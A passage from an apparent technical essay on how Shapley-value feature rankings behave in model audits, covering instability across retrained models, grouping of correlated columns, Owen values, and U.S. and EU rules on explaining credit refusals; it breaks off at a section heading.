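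Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In the tumour data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and they changed order in 48% of comparisons. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and they changed order in only 2%. A loan dataset had three correlated pairs, none of them unstable. Either order is equally likely when two columns are fully interchangeable, but real columns are only approximately so.

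### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In 52 datasets (68%), there was at least one such pair for which each of the two possible orders appeared in more than 10% of the models.

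The paper's introduction describes the 68% figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. But a dataset counted toward that figure if any correlated pair failed, even two features near the bottom of the list. Datasets with more features have more pairs that can fail, and the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because a sample of 20 models often misses unstable pairs. But the survey could also overstate the rate. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of all models would still exceed the threshold in about 8% of such samples, and a large dataset has hundreds of pairs. The survey is good evidence that a typical table has some features whose order in the ranking depends on the seed, but it doesn't show how often the top feature changes.

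The result also concerns many models, whereas an audit often concerns one. A deployed model is fixed, so it has one ranking if the value function is also fixed and the computation is exact. Caraker and colleagues found that 50 seeds produced identical rankings when their training software used all rows and columns for every tree. The instability appears when somebody retrains the model or changes the data.

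Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are on average at least as unstable across retrained models as global rankings, because global rankings average over many inputs, which removes some of the variation. Their argument assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, but for some people one feature may lead by much more than it does on average. Still, they found instability in a simulated lender with five correlated income columns, where 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants had a top-ranked reason that depended on which of 25 models made the decision.

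The evidence from this experiment on text is preliminary and doesn't use Shapley values. A small language model was trained for sentiment five times, and the tokens of ten sentences were ranked by how much attention the model paid to them. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. The average Spearman correlation was 0.96, but 14.5% of neighbouring pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad".

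### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training several models, averaging each feature's global importance over them, and allowing ties. They call this remedy DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. It gives up completeness in exchange for stability and leaves the deployed model unchanged.

The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are in importance. Let Δ be the average gap between their importances and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. Averaging over M models puts the pair in the wrong order with probability of about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this probability below 5% requires M ≥ 2.71σ²/Δ². If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", Δ is about 0.15σ, so about 120 are needed.

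The measured flip rates for that pair were 45% with one model, 45% with averages over ten and 30% with averages over 25. Caraker and colleagues report that the rate fell to zero with averages over 50, but they had trained only 50 models for this test. If each average used all of them, the averages were identical and the ranking couldn't flip. The formula predicts a rate of about 14% for averages over 50.

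When two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no finite number of models settles their order. Their averages will still almost never be exactly equal, so the auditor needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

The average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the deployed model does. If the deployed model ranks k above j and most retrained models do the reverse, the average gives the wrong ranking for the deployed model. The method also requires retraining, which takes little compute for a small table, but an outside auditor who can only query a large language model cannot retrain it.

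### Grouping correlated columns

Grouping can also prevent rankings from changing. The following example adds numbers to one that Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) give in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. Two columns are nearly identical, such as two measurements of the same income, and a third is independent of both. Every column averages zero. Model 1 adds up all three columns. Model 2 doubles the first, ignores the second and adds the third. Their predictions are almost the same for everyone in the data. The table shows the marginal Shapley scores, which are calculated by filling in absent columns without regard to the present ones, for a person whose values are 1, 1 and 1.5.

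| Player | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First column | 1 | 2 |
| Second column | 1 | 0 |
| Third column | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| First and second merged | 2 | 2 |

When the columns are treated separately, column 3 ranks highest for Model 1 and column 1 ranks highest for Model 2. If columns 1 and 2 are merged, their group ranks highest for both models.

Another way to get stable scores is to use the conditional value function, which fills in absent columns based on the present ones. Under it, each of the first two columns scores about 1 in both models. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The distance between two models here is the root-mean-square difference of their predictions on the population, and the distance between two explanations is measured in the same way, over all the features' scores. With conditional Shapley scores, the explanations are never further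 apart than the models. Marginal scores have no such guarantee. They depend on combinations of values that may never occur in the data, so two models can agree on every real person and still get different marginal scores.

But stability under the conditional value function has drawbacks. Model 2 ignores the second column, yet that column gets a score of 1. Credit also spreads across correlated columns. If ten columns are near-copies, each gets about a tenth of their combined contribution, so a column that carries important information can rank below a less useful independent one. Merging the ten columns gives them one score for their combined contribution.

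The main result on grouping is that the marginal and conditional value functions agree after merging if the groups are independent of one another. Every coalition in the merged game consists of whole groups, so the present columns carry no information about the absent ones. Averaging over the absent columns therefore gives the same result whether or not one conditions on the present columns. Each group's marginal and conditional scores are then equal, so the guarantee for conditional scores also applies to marginal ones. This holds for any model, including one with interactions between groups.

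Summing doesn't have this property. In one of their examples, a model multiplies x₂ by x₃ and doesn't use x₁, which is correlated with x₂. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, merging gives each group half of the product under either value function. Summing the separate scores instead makes the groups' totals depend on the value function.

The guarantee limits how far scores can move on average over the population, but the ranking for an individual can still change. A small change to the model can reverse the order of two feature groups with nearly equal scores.

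### Finding the groups

The theorem requires groups that are close to independent. To find them, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient, which is based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each pair of features, they lay many grids over the scatter plot and compute the mutual information between a point's row and its column in each grid. They divide each result by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns in that grid, whichever is smaller, and take the largest value. The coefficient is zero only if the features are independent. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly joins the most strongly related features or groups, stopping at a threshold the analyst chooses.

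One test of the method used seven simulated variables that form three independent groups. The first group contains a variable and noisy versions of its square, its sine and its half. The second contains the two coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the third contains a single variable. The method recovered all three groups. Ordinary correlation, with the same threshold, joined only the variable and its half, because it measures straight-line relationships.

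That experiment shows that the method can find groups, but it doesn't show that the resulting rankings are stable. Simulations by Caraker and colleagues provide some evidence for stability. They used four independent groups of five columns, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Across retrained models, columns from the same group changed order in 48% of comparisons, while columns from different groups did so in fewer than 2%.

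Real columns rarely fall into such clean groups. The coefficient compares two columns at a time, so it can miss a column that depends on several others only jointly, like the fourth coin in the earlier counterexample to groupShapley's theorem. Choosing a different threshold can also change the partition and the scores. And the method needs a population of inputs with the same columns, so an auditor can't use it to group the words of a single prompt.

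### The order inside a group

Merging columns into one score loses their ranking within the group. In the table of the two models, the merged score is 2 whether the model uses both income columns or only one. Five merged columns have 120 possible orders, and the group's score is compatible with all of them.

Losing the order of near-copies may matter little if the question is what kind of information the training procedure tends to rely on, since retraining could reverse that order anyway. In a deployed model, though, the order is fixed. Model 2 ignores the second column, and the separate marginal scores of 2 and 0 show this for the person in the example. An auditor who needs to know whether a particular column affects the deployed model's decisions has to look at that column separately, even if retraining might change the answer.

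## Which audit conclusions a Shapley score can support

Auditors who cite a Shapley ranking as evidence usually rely on an argument like this one, though they seldom write it out:

1. The scores are well defined.
2. The ranking is stable.
3. A high rank means that the model relied on the feature.
4. So the ranking is evidence about why the model made its decision.

Each premise holds under some conditions, and the published critics attack different ones.

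### Are the scores well defined?

For a given choice of players, value function and reference, only one set of scores has the four Shapley properties. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that the modeller still has to decide which columns count as players. Their example has three columns, A, B and C, where C always equals B. B might be a sensitive characteristic and C a neutral-looking proxy for it.

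Suppose the auditor fills in absent columns conditionally, and a coalition scores 1 if it contains A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise. If only A and B are players, each gets 1/2. If C is also a player, A gets 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. B, the sensitive column, has lost two thirds of its score, and even B and C together get only 1/3. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model would therefore report different numbers if only one of them counted C as a player.

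One good reply is to use causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, then C scores zero and the other two keep the scores they had without it. The other good reply, which Merrick and Taly favour, is to use the marginal value function, which always gives a score of zero to a column the model ignores.

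Kumar and colleagues think both replies have drawbacks. With causal orders, the scores depend on how much the auditor knows about the causes. The marginal value function runs the model on impossible rows, like the car that was both red and blue. These objections are fair, but they don't make the scores ill defined. They show that the premise holds for a declared game but not for a feature's importance in general.

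### Is the ranking stable?

Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model can rank income first after one training run and debt-to-income ratio first after the next, so the reason on a refusal notice depends on the random seed. The best reply is that a notice explains one refusal by one deployed model, and they agree that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

Estimation error is a separate problem. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found that the rankings from the SHAP software almost never matched the exact rankings for the classifiers they tested. With six columns, an auditor can avoid this error by evaluating all 64 coalitions.

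Regrouping can change even an exact ranking of a fixed model, so the premise needs the words "for these players" added to it.

### Does a high rank mean that the model relied on the feature?

Huang and Marques-Silva also compare exact Shapley values with a logical standard. An *irreducible explanation* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, but no longer do if any one feature is left out. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set.

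Their three-feature example is easier to follow as a lending rule. For a secured loan, the model ignores income and approves if the collateral is sufficient. For an unsecured loan, it ignores collateral and approves if the applicant has a steady income. The value of a coalition is the average output (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) over all possible combinations of the absent features, weighted equally. Two applicants for secured loans both have a steady income, but only one has sufficient collateral and gets the loan.

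| Feature | Approved applicant | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of loan | 0 | −1/4 |
| Collateral | +3/8 | −3/8 |
| Steady income | +1/8 | +1/8 |

For the approved applicant, the type of loan and the collateral together guarantee approval, and so do the collateral and the income. All three features are therefore relevant, yet the type of loan has a Shapley score of zero. Adding it after the collateral raises the average from 3/4 to 1, adding it after the income lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, and the two effects cancel. For the refused applicant, the type of loan and the collateral guarantee refusal whatever the income is, so income is irrelevant, yet it has a score of +1/8.

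*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem partly to coalitions that shouldn't count when assigning importance. Merging the type of loan with the collateral leaves some coalitions out, but it doesn't help here, since income keeps its +1/8.

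A defender of Shapley values can reply, following Merrick and Taly, that every score compares the decision with a reference. The reference here includes unsecured loans, for which income matters. If the auditor compares the refused applicant only with other people seeking secured loans, income scores zero, as the critics want. On this view, +1/8 is correct for the broader reference, but the refused applicant probably wasn't asking for that comparison.

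I think this reply justifies the calculation but not the premise. A reader who sees a zero beside "type of loan" will conclude that the model ignored it, even though the type of loan determines which of the other two features the model uses.

A model can also be said to rely on a feature if changing that feature would change the output a lot, and Shapley values are a poor guide to that too. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the features are 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature gets 5/3. Raising the first by 1 brings the output to 5.5, while raising the last by 1 brings it to 15. An equal split is sensible for dividing credit among factors that are all necessary, but someone who wanted to raise the output couldn't tell from it which feature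 to change.

A single feature's score can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, compared with an average of 0, so x gets a score of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, although they may take the positive score to mean that a higher x would raise it.

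### Sorting claims by what would overturn them

An auditor who concludes that a ranking is "evidence about the decision" could be making claims of very different strength. The auditor can separate these claims by asking what finding would require withdrawing each one.

| Claim | What would overturn it | Can regrouping overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to X | Changing X alone never changes the output | No |
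| X pushed towards refusal | Another reasonable reference or grouping gives X the opposite sign | Yes, unless X pushes the same way in every context |
| X ranks above Y | Another reasonable reference or grouping reverses their order | Yes, unless features interact only in pairs and both stay separate |
| X was the main reason | Some other feature or group scores higher | Yes, in most cases |
| Protected features account for under 10% | A different split, or a different list of protected features, gives a larger share | Yes |

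"X was the main reason" is the most fragile of these when X is a single column, because the auditor has to compare X with all the other columns, and there is no natural way to divide those up. "X pushed towards refusal" is often safer. For example, if a larger debt never helps an applicant, whatever the other columns contain, then a debt above the reference can't get a positive score under any grouping.

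The 10% claim can fail even in an additive model, because positive and negative contributions cancel within a column. Suppose age has an absolute score of 1 and the other columns' absolute scores add up to 8, so age's share is 11%. If an analyst splits available credit (+2) into the credit limit (+3) and the current balance (−1), the other columns' total rises to 10 and age's share falls to 9%.

A feature with a small share can also decide the outcome. If an applicant misses the cut-off by half a point and their age lowered their score by one point, they would have got the loan if not for their age, whatever percentage the report gives.

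### Why a near-zero score doesn't show non-use

A feature that the model uses can score zero because its effects in different contexts cancel, as in the lending rule. It can also score zero because the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, or close to zero because many near-copies share the credit. In prompts, a piece of text can receive little credit while changing how the model responds to everything else, as the one-sentence persona did in Mohammadi's study.

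Someone can also design a model to produce a Shapley score of zero. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who designed models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP creates, so the scores make the models look fair.

Changing only X in a complete application and comparing the outputs is a better test of whether the model responds to X than a Shapley score. If the outputs differ, and repeated runs of the same application give the same output, this proves that the model responds to X, however the other columns are grouped. A model that treats odd inputs differently is also less of a problem, because both versions of the application can be realistic.

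If absent columns take fixed values, or values drawn independently of the present ones, an exact, non-zero Shapley value for X supports the claim that X changed the model's output somewhere. This follows from the null player property. But the change may have occurred only on an input that combines two people's data and that no lender will ever see. Under the conditional value function, a column can have a non-zero Shapley value even if the model ignores it, as with the postcode in the credit model.

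Direct tests can also miss a model's dependence on a feature. In the lending rule, changing the approved applicant's loan from secured to unsecured leaves the approval in place because the applicant also has a steady income. The test reveals the dependence only for applicants who have sufficient collateral or a steady income, but not both. One changed output proves that the model responds to X, but unchanged outputs, however many, are only evidence that it doesn't. If the model responds to X for 1% of applicants, an auditor needs to test 299 randomly chosen applicants for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

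(Changing a protected column also says nothing about proxies. A lender's model may have no column for race and still treat people differently by postcode.)

### One refusal, two notices

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points for six columns and refuses everyone below a cut-off. For one refused applicant, the Shapley scores, which are invented, show how many points each column gained or lost compared with the average applicant.

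| Column | Score | Reason category |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | −30 | Income and debts |
| Time in current job | −20 | Stability |
| Recent credit inquiries | −18 | New credit |
| Recently opened accounts | −16 | New credit |
| Time at current address | +14 | Stability |
| Income | +9 | Income and debts |

The lender's notice lists the two largest reasons for the refusal. When each column is scored separately, these are the debt-to-income ratio and the time in the current job. When the columns are scored by category, the reasons are new credit (−34) followed by income and debts (−21), and stability (−6) is left out.

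The main reason has changed, and the job is no longer listed because a long stay at the same address offsets most of its effect. An applicant who gets the first notice would probably try to pay off debt, while one who gets the second would probably apply for fewer new accounts. The model, the applicant and all six scores are the same in both cases. Because the scorecard is additive, merging the features gives the same totals as summing their scores.

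Listing more reasons reduces the problem. A notice that listed the four largest column reasons would name every column that counted against the applicant, including both parts of "new credit". But a reader could see that the new-credit columns matter together only if the notice also gave the scores, which refusal notices don't usually do.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. The version that took effect on July 21, 2026, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons. When a scoring system makes the decision, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave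 out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary doesn't require a particular number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary gives two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

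For an additive scorecard, both methods produce Shapley values if the auditor fills in absent columns without regard to the present ones. A column's Shapley value is then the applicant's points minus the average points in the reference group. The two methods differ only in their reference group, but that can change which column is the larger reason. In the example, the applicant might have 10 points for the debt-to-income ratio, against an average of 40 for all applicants and 24 for those who barely passed. If the average for time in the current job is the same in both groups, that column's Shapley value stays at −20 while the ratio's changes from −30 to −14. Time in the job then becomes the larger reason, although the lender has followed an approved method in both cases.

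A more complex model has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs a substitute, and Shapley values are one candidate. The commentary doesn't mention them. Its most relevant wording for choosing the players is the phrase "actually considered or scored", which favours columns over broad categories. "New credit" relates to two scored factors, but it may not be specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew two relevant circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) noted that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023, printed in the Federal Register in 2024) told lenders not to use overly broad or vague reasons that obscure the specific ones, which would have counted against the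 category notice. The agency described the withdrawals as not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The Act, the regulation and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons.

A claim that a protected characteristic accounts for "under 10%" of the attribution looks odd under the rules for credit scoring. Age is the only protected characteristic that a qualifying credit scoring system may use as a variable, and the system may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A report that race had a 9% share of the attribution would therefore describe a violation.

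The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 to remove liability for neutral criteria that merely have unequal effects, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Such criteria now count as discrimination only if somebody designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A Shapley score for postcode can't show whether anyone had that intention. Two organisations sued over the amendments in October, and the rule was still in effect in early November, according to the Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

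Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that cover known risks. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Neither article mentions Shapley values, requires a ranking of features, or specifies how finely an explanation should divide the input.

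Article 13 doesn't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation moved the start date for high-risk uses such as credit from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

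It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13 but not Article 86. That suggests Article 86 kept the general application date of August 2, 2026. But it applies only to decisions that involve high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A refused applicant who invoked Article 86 today might well face a dispute over whether it covers any decisions before December 2027.

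Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are among the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that Article 13 will require providers to disclose. That seems plausible where people's rights depend on the ranking, but their reading of the Act doesn't bind regulators. If the researchers are right, the same reasoning would apply to a ranking that depends on how features are grouped.

### Who chooses the players

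The law leaves the choice of grouping open, so the lender usually makes it. The lender also built the table, named the columns and wrote the list of reason categories, and it may have a stake in the result. The six columns in the example can be grouped in 203 ways, and a lender could quickly try them all and keep the grouping that gives the least embarrassing main reason.

Some methods are harder to detect. A lender could reduce a sensitive column's conditional score by adding a neutral column that tracks it, as in the example with columns A, B and C. It could also change the input. In Hwang and colleagues' example, a lender who fears a lawsuit puts ages into ranges before computing the scores. An outside auditor who receives only the processed table can try other groupings of its columns, but can't recover the original ages.

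Kumar and colleagues cite a study of a corporate data science team in which managers judged a model useful because some of its highly weighted features matched their intuitions. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent and still used them to decide whether a model was ready for release. People like these could easily keep adjusting the feature categories until the list of attributions looks sensible, without being dishonest.

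Auditors also have interests, and they can find a defensible grouping that suits them. A consultant paid by the lender may prefer an unremarkable result, while a journalist or campaign group may prefer a striking one. Mohammadi calls the same problem in prompts *prompt hacking*, which means choosing a wording for the result it produces. The remedy there is to state in advance which edits only change how a question is presented and which are meant to change the answer. The equivalent for an audit is to fix the players before anyone sees a score.

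Refused applicants have the best claim to a say in how features are grouped, but they usually have none. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs groups they can act on, such as "recently opened accounts". "Stability" doesn't meet that need because it combines a short time in one job with a long time at one address.

### Disqualified, or usable once declared?

One view is that this disqualifies Shapley rankings as evidence. If an interested party can change the main reason without changing the model, the main reason reflects that party's choices rather than the model. Kumar and colleagues come close to this view. They call the Shapley framework ill-suited as a general solution to measuring feature importance and advise against using it except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

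Mohammadi takes the opposing view that the scores are usable as long as the analyst declares the players, the reference, the scale and the uncertainty. Many respectable measurements depend on a choice of units. For example, which of two cities is larger can depend on whether the count includes the suburbs, but population figures are still useful when the boundary is stated.

The comparison with cities supports the second view up to a point. A reader who knows each district's population can redraw the city's boundary and add up the new total. The reader can add Shapley scores for columns in the same way only if a merged group's score equals the sum of its columns' scores, and the published scores alone aren't enough to check that. If the auditor declares the grouping, the reader knows which question the auditor asked, but not what the answer would have been for another grouping.

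Declaring the grouping and baseline is enough to support a claim that states both, such as "among these six columns, compared with the average applicant, the debt-to-income ratio lowered the score most". An applicant or a court will read "the debt-to-income ratio was the main reason" as true however the columns are grouped, so that claim also requires the ranking to hold under other groupings a reasonable person might have chosen. In the example, the ranking doesn't hold. An auditor could still report that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, recent inquiries and new accounts each lowered the score, because that stays true when somebody relabels the categories.

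The case for disqualifying a Shapley score is strongest when the audited party picked the grouping after seeing the scores and nobody else can run the model. Even an accurate declaration of the grouping is then nearly worthless, because the reader can't tell whether the party considered one grouping or 203.

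## Methods that keep scores consistent across levels

Unlike ordinary Shapley values, the Owen values of the words in a phrase always add up to the phrase's own score, so readers can move between the two levels without running the model again.

### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen introduced the value in 1977 for games whose players belong to fixed groups. Suppose there are k groups, and player i belongs to group G, which has g members. The Owen value of i is

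Ωᵢ = Σ Σ [ |H|! (k − |H| − 1)! / k! ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ].

The first sum runs over every set H of groups other than G, and Q contains all the players in those groups. The second sum runs over every set S of other members of G. The formula applies Shapley's weights twice, first to the groups and then to the members of G. The result is i's average marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

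In the spam filter for "free gift card", let "gift card" be a group. Four of the six possible orders keep the phrase together:

- free, gift, card
- free, card, gift
- gift, card, free
- card, gift, free

Adding the last word raises the score from 0 to 1, so "free" gets 1/2, and "gift" and "card" get 1/4 each. The values for "gift" and "card" add up to 1/2, the phrase's merged score, whereas their ordinary Shapley values add up to 2/3.

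The same holds in every game. In any permitted order, let Q be the players that arrive before group G. The members of G arrive one after another, so their contributions add up to v(Q ∪ G) − v(Q). This is also what G contributes as a single merged player. Every order of the groups is equally common among the permitted orders, so averaging gives G's merged Shapley value. ∎

The drawback is the loss of symmetry between individual players, which Naudot and colleagues list as the one classical property that the Owen value lacks. The three words play the same part in the spam filter, yet "free" gets twice as much as "gift". No rule can treat both the words and the two groups equally, because "free" would have to get 1/3 for the words to be equal and 1/2 for the groups to be equal.

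The Owen value makes word scores comparable between models with different tokenizers. If each word is a group and its tokens are the members, the word's total equals its score as a single player, however the tokenizer splits it. So if two models give the same output for every text made of whole words, each word gets the same total in both.

In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) use the two levels to explain models that predict future interactions from a record of past events. Each event is a group of features, including its time. An exact calculation would still require exponentially many coalitions, so they sample coalitions of events and subsets of one event's features, then run the model on every combination of the two. The scores for individual features revealed that a widely used implementation extracted the timestamps incorrectly,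 a fault that a score for the whole event could hardly have located.

### Another partition still gives other scores

Owen values are consistent across two levels of one hierarchy, but they can differ between hierarchies. The fraud filter from earlier adds 3 when "urgent", "wire" and "transfer" are all present, and 1.2 when "lottery" is present. The columns below show the Owen values when the auditor groups different pairs of words.

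| Word | No pair | "wire", "transfer" | "urgent", "transfer" | "urgent", "wire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "wire" | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "transfer" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| "lottery" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Any of the four words can rank first. To promote one of the first three, the auditor only has to pair the other two.

Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different partitions, and recommend grouping features only when they form a real unit of meaning or operation. In their fraud-detection example, a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN all describe the same suspicious login, so it is sensible to group them. The group's Owen values show how the credit divides among the three signals, which a merged score doesn't show. The advice is less helpful for the filter, where an auditor could defend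 either grouping "wire transfer" as a natural phrase or leaving every word separate.

### Trees of groups

Groups can contain smaller groups. Rashid and colleagues give a recursive formula for trees in which every split has two branches. If a region T splits into T₁ and T₂, and player i is in T₁, then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁).

The set Q contains the players already present and starts empty at the top of the tree. The two terms cover the equally likely cases in which T₂ arrives before or after T₁. When the calculation reaches a region it won't split further, each member gets an equal share of the region's contribution, [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|.

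In an exact calculation, splitting a region further never changes a score outside it, because the region is always included or removed as a whole when the other players are scored. This is an advantage over ordinary Shapley values, where splitting one phrase can change the score of a distant word. An auditor can therefore examine one paragraph word by word and leave the others whole without changing their scores.

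The scores still depend on the shape of the tree. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all four words of a sentence are present and 0 otherwise. A tree that first splits the sentence in half gives each word 1/4. A tree that removes one word at a time gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, even though the words are interchangeable.

A balanced tree with d levels of splits has 2ᵈ final regions and 2ᵈ contexts for each, so the number of evaluations grows in proportion to 4ᵈ. Zhou and colleagues use wider branches, dividing 50 features into two groups, each with five subgroups of five features, and put the number of evaluations at 4,096. Counting every distinct coalition needed to score all 50 features gives 9,724. Both figures are far smaller than the roughly 10¹⁵ coalitions in the ordinary game.

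That is still too many runs for images, so the explainers that Rashid and colleagues compare use a fixed number. They repeatedly split the region with the highest total score, so, like MExGen, they can miss a region whose positive and negative parts cancel. They divide each unsplit region's score equally within it, which is also why PartitionSHAP gives some tokens tied scores.

### Crediting sources instead of pieces

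In a market for training data, a provider who opens extra accounts to collect more payments has every reason to hide the connection between them. Burnat and Davidson therefore propose building the groups from evidence. They call the result a *quotient semivalue*. A semivalue averages marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size, so Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues. The procedure has four steps:

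1. Link any two submitted examples that the evidence identifies as the same item. The evidence might be matching file fingerprints, similar content or licence records.
2. Treat each connected set of examples as one cluster, and each cluster as one player.
3. Replace each cluster with a standard version, such as one copy of a repeated example, and compute the clusters' scores.
4. Divide each cluster's score among the accounts that contributed to it.

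Removing the extra copies in step 3 is recoding, because it changes the learning algorithm's input. Burnat and Davidson show that if the removal changes no coalition's value by more than Δ, it changes no cluster's score by more than 2Δ.

Let φₖ be the score of cluster k, and aₖ the provider's share of it. The provider receives Σ aₖφₖ. Splitting an account gains nothing under two conditions:

- The split leaves every cluster and its standard version unchanged.
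- The provider's new accounts together have the same share of each cluster as the original account had.

Under the first condition every φₖ stays the same, and under the second every aₖ does, so the total payment can't change. ∎

Dividing each cluster's credit equally among its accounts can break the second condition. If a provider shares a cluster with one other account, splitting its account in two raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3, so the original problem recurs within the cluster. Dividing the credit in proportion to the number of distinct examples each account contributed avoids this, provided that the ownership of each example is clear and the split can't alter the counts.

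When the conditions hold only approximately, the change in payment is at most A + L + D + 2Kη. A measures the extra share gained inside clusters, L is the value of pieces that end up in new clusters, D is the change in the scores of the provider's remaining clusters, and η is the largest estimation error for any of the K clusters. The bound applies only if each of the provider's original clusters still has a counterpart after the split.

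Burnat and Davidson tested the method in their simulated market of eight providers. The table gives the provider's payment after the manipulation as a multiple of the honest payment.

| What the provider does | Accounts as players | Clusters of similar examples | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Duplicates examples and splits them among accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

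Comparing data for similarity can detect copies but not a clean split, because the separate parts of a dataset needn't resemble each other. Accepting looser matches raised the gain from a clean split to 1.84, since the clusters now joined data from unrelated providers. In another test, a false-merge rate of 40% under equal sharing raised the gain to 2.46, while failing to link related data never raised it above 1.13 alone.

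The right threshold also depends on the data. For news texts, similarity thresholds up to 0.90 removed the gain, but thresholds of 0.95 and above did not. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. No threshold can determine whether identical data comes from one provider with two accounts or from two independent providers, because the submissions are the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires information from outside the data.

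### What would count as a source in an input audit

For a table, the closest equivalent of a verified source is the original column, before anyone encoded or split it. Records of the data pipeline can show that 15 occupation columns came from one occupation field. An auditor can then treat the field as one player, and further encoding won't change the field's total attribution as long as the model's outputs for complete, valid rows stay the same. A lender that supplies both the table and the records of where its columns came from is vouching for its own data, so the records are good evidence only if the auditor can check them.

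Parts of some prompts also have identifiable sources. If an AI system adds three retrieved documents to a user's question, the system's log can show where each document begins and ends. Similarly, a word is the source of its tokens. But the phrases within a sentence have no owner and no earlier undivided form, so there is no origin to verify. Evidence of origin therefore settles the cases where merging was already the better choice, but it doesn't settle whether to merge the words in "gift card".

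Grouping by similarity is a riskier substitute. It might correctly join three mentions of an applicant's nationality, but it could also join "the applicant has repaid the loan" with "the applicant has not repaid the loan", and their effects would cancel. An auditor explaining a prompt as written should also skip Burnat and Davidson's third step. The model received all three mentions, so deleting two would change the prompt being explained.

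### Boundaries from the structure of a document

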